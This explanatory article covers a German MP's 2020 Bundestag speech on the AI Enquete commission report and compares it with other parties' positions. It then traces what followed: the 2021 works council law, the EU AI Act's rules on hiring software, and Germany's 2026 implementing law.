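Biadacz said that AI was already helping to save lives in medicine, because doctors could evaluate images faster and make better diagnoses. In further training, he said, platforms that used AI could already offer people individual lessons more quickly. The only specific project he mentioned in the speech was MILLA, a learning platform that the CDU/CSU group had proposed and that was also meant to use AI. He did not refer to the national training platform that the commission had recommended.

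Speaking for himself, Biadacz said, "For me as a labour market politician, AI is a huge opportunity." He accepted that some jobs would disappear but thought politicians should not stop at saying so. He expected a great many new jobs in high-tech industry, and also for people without a university degree. He gave no figures and did not say outright that the gains would exceed the losses, but he was more confident than his project group, which had left that question open.

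Biadacz wanted parliament to ensure that nobody felt left behind. He said everyone should be able to take part in AI, and some SPD members joined his own group in applauding. He did not explain how parliament could achieve these aims. MILLA was the only measure he named for people who lose their jobs.

He said less about risk and regulation. He told the house that opportunities also bring risks and that the Bundestag was the place to discuss them, but he did not name any specific risks. Parliament and society would have to fight for "ethical guardrails" together. He said AI had to be a tool that serves people, and he said twice that the human being stands at the centre. Nearly every speaker that morning could have agreed with these statements. He did not mention risk classes, data protection or liability, so the speech does not show which side he took in the dispute over criticality levels.

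Biadacz called the report the "starting shot" for an open debate, not just an 800-page PDF file that members might store on their iPads. He said "final report" was the wrong name for it because the future began with it. In the same passage he asked the house to end the debate, which was probably a slip.

Biadacz spent a good part of the speech arguing with the Left party, which had abstained when the commission voted on the report. He said he would have preferred a yes or a no, since that too was part of democracy. Jan Korte of the Left called out that this seemed to be a trauma for the CDU/CSU, and Biadacz replied that the trauma was on the Left's side. Korte's colleague Jessica Tatti objected that she understood democracy differently. When Biadacz raised the abstention again, she told him that everyone had heard about it by now, and when he finished speaking, Korte asked whether he could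 say something more about it.

### How the other speakers differed

Biadacz had taken up a complaint from Hansjörg Durz, who spoke shortly before him and called it a pity that the Left could not bring itself to support a compromise it had helped negotiate. Stefan Sauer, the commission's deputy chair, had been harsher, saying that the commission had lost both the Left and the AfD, or rather that they had taken their leave. He was wrong about the AfD's vote, since Peter Felser of the AfD had already told the house that his group approved the report and had added several opinions of its own. Petra Sitte of the Left said her group was discontented because the majority had kept the public out for at least a year and a half, had put Germany's position as a business location before the common good, and had not demanded an immediate ban on autonomous weapons. She also said the potential for conflict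 had been especially great in the project groups on work and the economy.

Durz and Sauer said more about policy than Biadacz did. Durz spoke mostly about social media. He wanted researchers to have access to the networks' data and publishers to label articles written by AI, and he said the coalition was already acting on the report's call to reform competition law. Sauer warned against excessive regulation that would weaken companies' ability to compete. He wanted rules to depend on where and how a system is used. He also said that 500 of the report's 800 pages were written jointly, and that about 270 people had contributed directly or indirectly.

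Nadine Schön, the first CDU/CSU speaker, said that her group had filed a dissenting opinion, a point the joint text leaves open, arguing for a data policy more open to innovation. She wanted to move from collecting as little data as possible to handling data carefully, with shared data pools managed by trustees. She also rejected fine distinctions between risk classes and wanted regulation to start from the context of use. She did not say who had signed the opinion, so it cannot be attributed to Biadacz, though he did not distance himself from it.

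The SPD disagreed with its coalition partner on both points. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre presented an SPD dissenting opinion in favour of several levels of regulation, arguing that a photo filter and an autonomous weapon carry different risks. She was astonished that some dissenting opinions would delete two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, those limiting the purpose of data collection and the amount collected. She did not say whose opinions she meant, but Schön's proposal on data was an obvious candidate.

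René Röspel, who had chaired their project group, offered the clearest contrast with Biadacz on jobs. Röspel said that people he met feared that a machine would take their job and that an algorithm would make decisions about them. He thought politicians knew fairly little about how many jobs would be lost, and wanted more research. He said that if, for example, robots replaced ten forklift drivers and twenty jobs appeared elsewhere, the balance would be positive, but the SPD cared about what happened to the ten drivers. In his view, the drivers would need training and support, and employees would need stronger co-determination to trust the technology. Daniela Kolbe, the commission's chair, also recommended the chapter on work to labour politicians for its proposals on co-determination.

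Biadacz's hope that nobody would be left behind is compatible with Röspel's example, but he did not mention works councils, co-determination or employee data. He was the last of fifteen speakers and may have seen no need to go through the recommendations again. The other three CDU/CSU speakers did not mention works councils either, so his omission fits his group's line and is weak evidence that he personally objected.

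The opposition had other priorities. Marc Jongen of the AfD considered the loss of millions of jobs unavoidable and wanted tax relief for start-ups, so that they would create as many new jobs in Germany as were lost. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP compared German calls for early regulation to the last runner in a race demanding a speed limit for the others. The Greens spoke mainly about climate protection, the pandemic and the poor state of public data.

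### A later remark on AI and work

Three years later Biadacz, by then in opposition, spoke on a related subject in the Bundestag's digital committee. The labour ministry was reporting on its Digital Work Society think tank, which also runs the ministry's AI observatory. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Biadacz said he had followed the think tank for a long time and had visited it when it was founded in 2018. He asked what had changed since the ministry reorganised it and what it now did.

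Ana Dujić, the unit's head, listed a planned law on employee data, the negotiations on EU rules for AI and for platform work, training for employees, and the use of AI in the ministry's own authorities. Biadacz said this sounded like a bloated bureaucracy and asked whether the unit was still agile enough to produce the results everyone was waiting for. Dujić said it was, with three teams in one large room, and he accepted her invitation to visit. He questioned how the ministry organised its work, not whether employees needed protection, and did not mention the Enquete commission. It is unverified whether he commented on the commission elsewhere, for instance in the Böblingen press.

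Dujić told the FDP's Maximilian Mordhorst at the same meeting that the ministry expected AI to change many jobs but, if anything, to increase the number of jobs in Germany. The SPD-led ministry was thus about as optimistic as Biadacz had been in 2020. Its view was still a forecast, and Dujić roughly estimated that fewer than 15 percent of small and medium-sized companies were using AI.

### The works council law of 2021

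The project group's recommendations on works councils had their main effect within seven months, when the Bundestag passed the *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz* (Works Council Modernisation Act) on 21 May 2021. Hubertus Heil, the SPD's labour minister, had drafted the law. Kolbe and Röspel (2021), in *Betriebsräte*, welcomed it that day, saying it took up the commission's first recommendations. The table compares the commission's recommendations with the law's provisions.

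| Recommendation | Works council law of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Easy access to outside experts | If a works council has to assess AI, the law presumes that it needs an expert |
| Involvement from the planning stage | The employer must inform and consult the works council about the planned use of AI |
| Co-determination and a right of initiative on training | Either side can ask a conciliation board to mediate, but the board cannot impose a result |
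| Meetings by video and electronic votes | Works councils can meet and pass resolutions by video permanently |
| Co-determination throughout a system's use | Not included |

The rule on experts probably makes the most practical difference. Previously, a works council that wanted outside advice might have to argue with the employer about whether it needed any. It no longer has to do so when the advice concerns AI, although the two sides must still agree on the expert and the fee. If management plans to use software that ranks job applicants, for example, the works council can first ask a specialist what data the supplier trained it on.

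The law also covers selection guidelines, the criteria by which a company chooses people for hiring, transfer or dismissal. Works councils already had a say in these. Kolbe and Röspel read the new provision as confirming that right where an AI system makes the selection, but its wording is narrower and refers to the use of AI in drawing up the guidelines. The difference matters if management writes the criteria itself and uses software only to rank people.

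Some of this did not come from the commission. Works councils had already met by video under temporary pandemic rules, and the 2018 coalition agreement had promised a stronger right of initiative on training. The provisions on AI are closer to the commission's work.

The law's largest omission is the continuing role that the project group wanted works councils to have once a learning system is in use. Kolbe and Röspel wanted works councils to stay involved while a system is in use and to be able to prevent discriminatory results. They wrote, without naming any individual, that the CDU/CSU had blocked a right of co-determination covering the whole networked process in a company. Their account comes from one coalition partner and was published four months before a federal election, but it fits the 2020 debate, in which only the SPD had pressed for stronger co-determination. No source connects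 Biadacz with the drafting of the law or with the decision to leave this right out.

The separate law on employee data was not passed either. In November 2023 Dujić hoped to present a draft by the end of the year. In May 2024 the German Trade Union Confederation was still asking for one, and the governing coalition collapsed that November before a bill reached the Bundestag.

### AI in hiring under the EU AI Act

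The EU went further than Germany on recruitment software. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes AI for hiring and personnel management as high-risk. This includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or assesses candidates, as well as systems that help to decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks according to a person's behaviour, or monitor performance. The list provides a clearer definition of such cases, which the CDU/CSU and SPD had asked for in 2020.

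Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and document how the system works. An employer who uses one must assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. Before introducing such a system at the workplace, the employer must also inform the affected employees and their representatives. The project group had wanted more than human oversight and had asked that a human make each personnel decision. The Act gives works councils a right to information but no veto. It is stricter than the project group was on emotion recognition, banning it at work except for medical or safety reasons.

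The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

The CDU/CSU group had tried to influence these rules from opposition. The digital committee considered its motion on the AI Act in November 2023, at the meeting where Biadacz questioned Dujić. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left criticised the motion for removing systems for job advertisements from the high-risk category, although such systems had already shown a risk of discrimination in practice. Only the CDU/CSU voted for the motion, and the committee recommended that the Bundestag reject it. Biadacz's colleague Reinhard Brandl presented the motion, and Biadacz did not speak on it. Biadacz was a full member of the committee, but the minutes record votes by group, so they do not show how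 he voted.

For German labour law, the Act's most important provision may be an opening clause that lets member states give employees more protection than the Act does. Oliver Suchy of the German Trade Union Confederation told the digital committee in May 2024 that lawmakers should treat it as an invitation to do so. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), he wanted companies to assess the effects of AI on their staff before introducing it, and called for "learning co-determination" for learning systems. He also reported that some pioneering companies already did more than the law required by assessing the social consequences of AI and sorting systems by criticality, much as Biadacz's project group had suggested. This is a union official's testimony about selected companies, but it indicates that the idea is workable where employer and works council both want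 it.

Germany took up its implementing law in 2026. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger introduced the subject to the Bundestag on 20 March with the story of a Munich founder whose first customer was an American company, because the legal framework in the United States was quicker and simpler (*Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, 2026). The Greens also found the government slow but put more weight on trustworthy AI, according to the title of their motion (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026).

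A national law of this kind mainly determines which authorities supervise AI. It cannot take recruitment software out of the high-risk category, because the EU regulation applies directly in Germany. It could use the opening clause to give works councils the continuing role that the 2021 law left out. It is unverified whether the law contains its own rules on hiring or whether Biadacz had any part in it.
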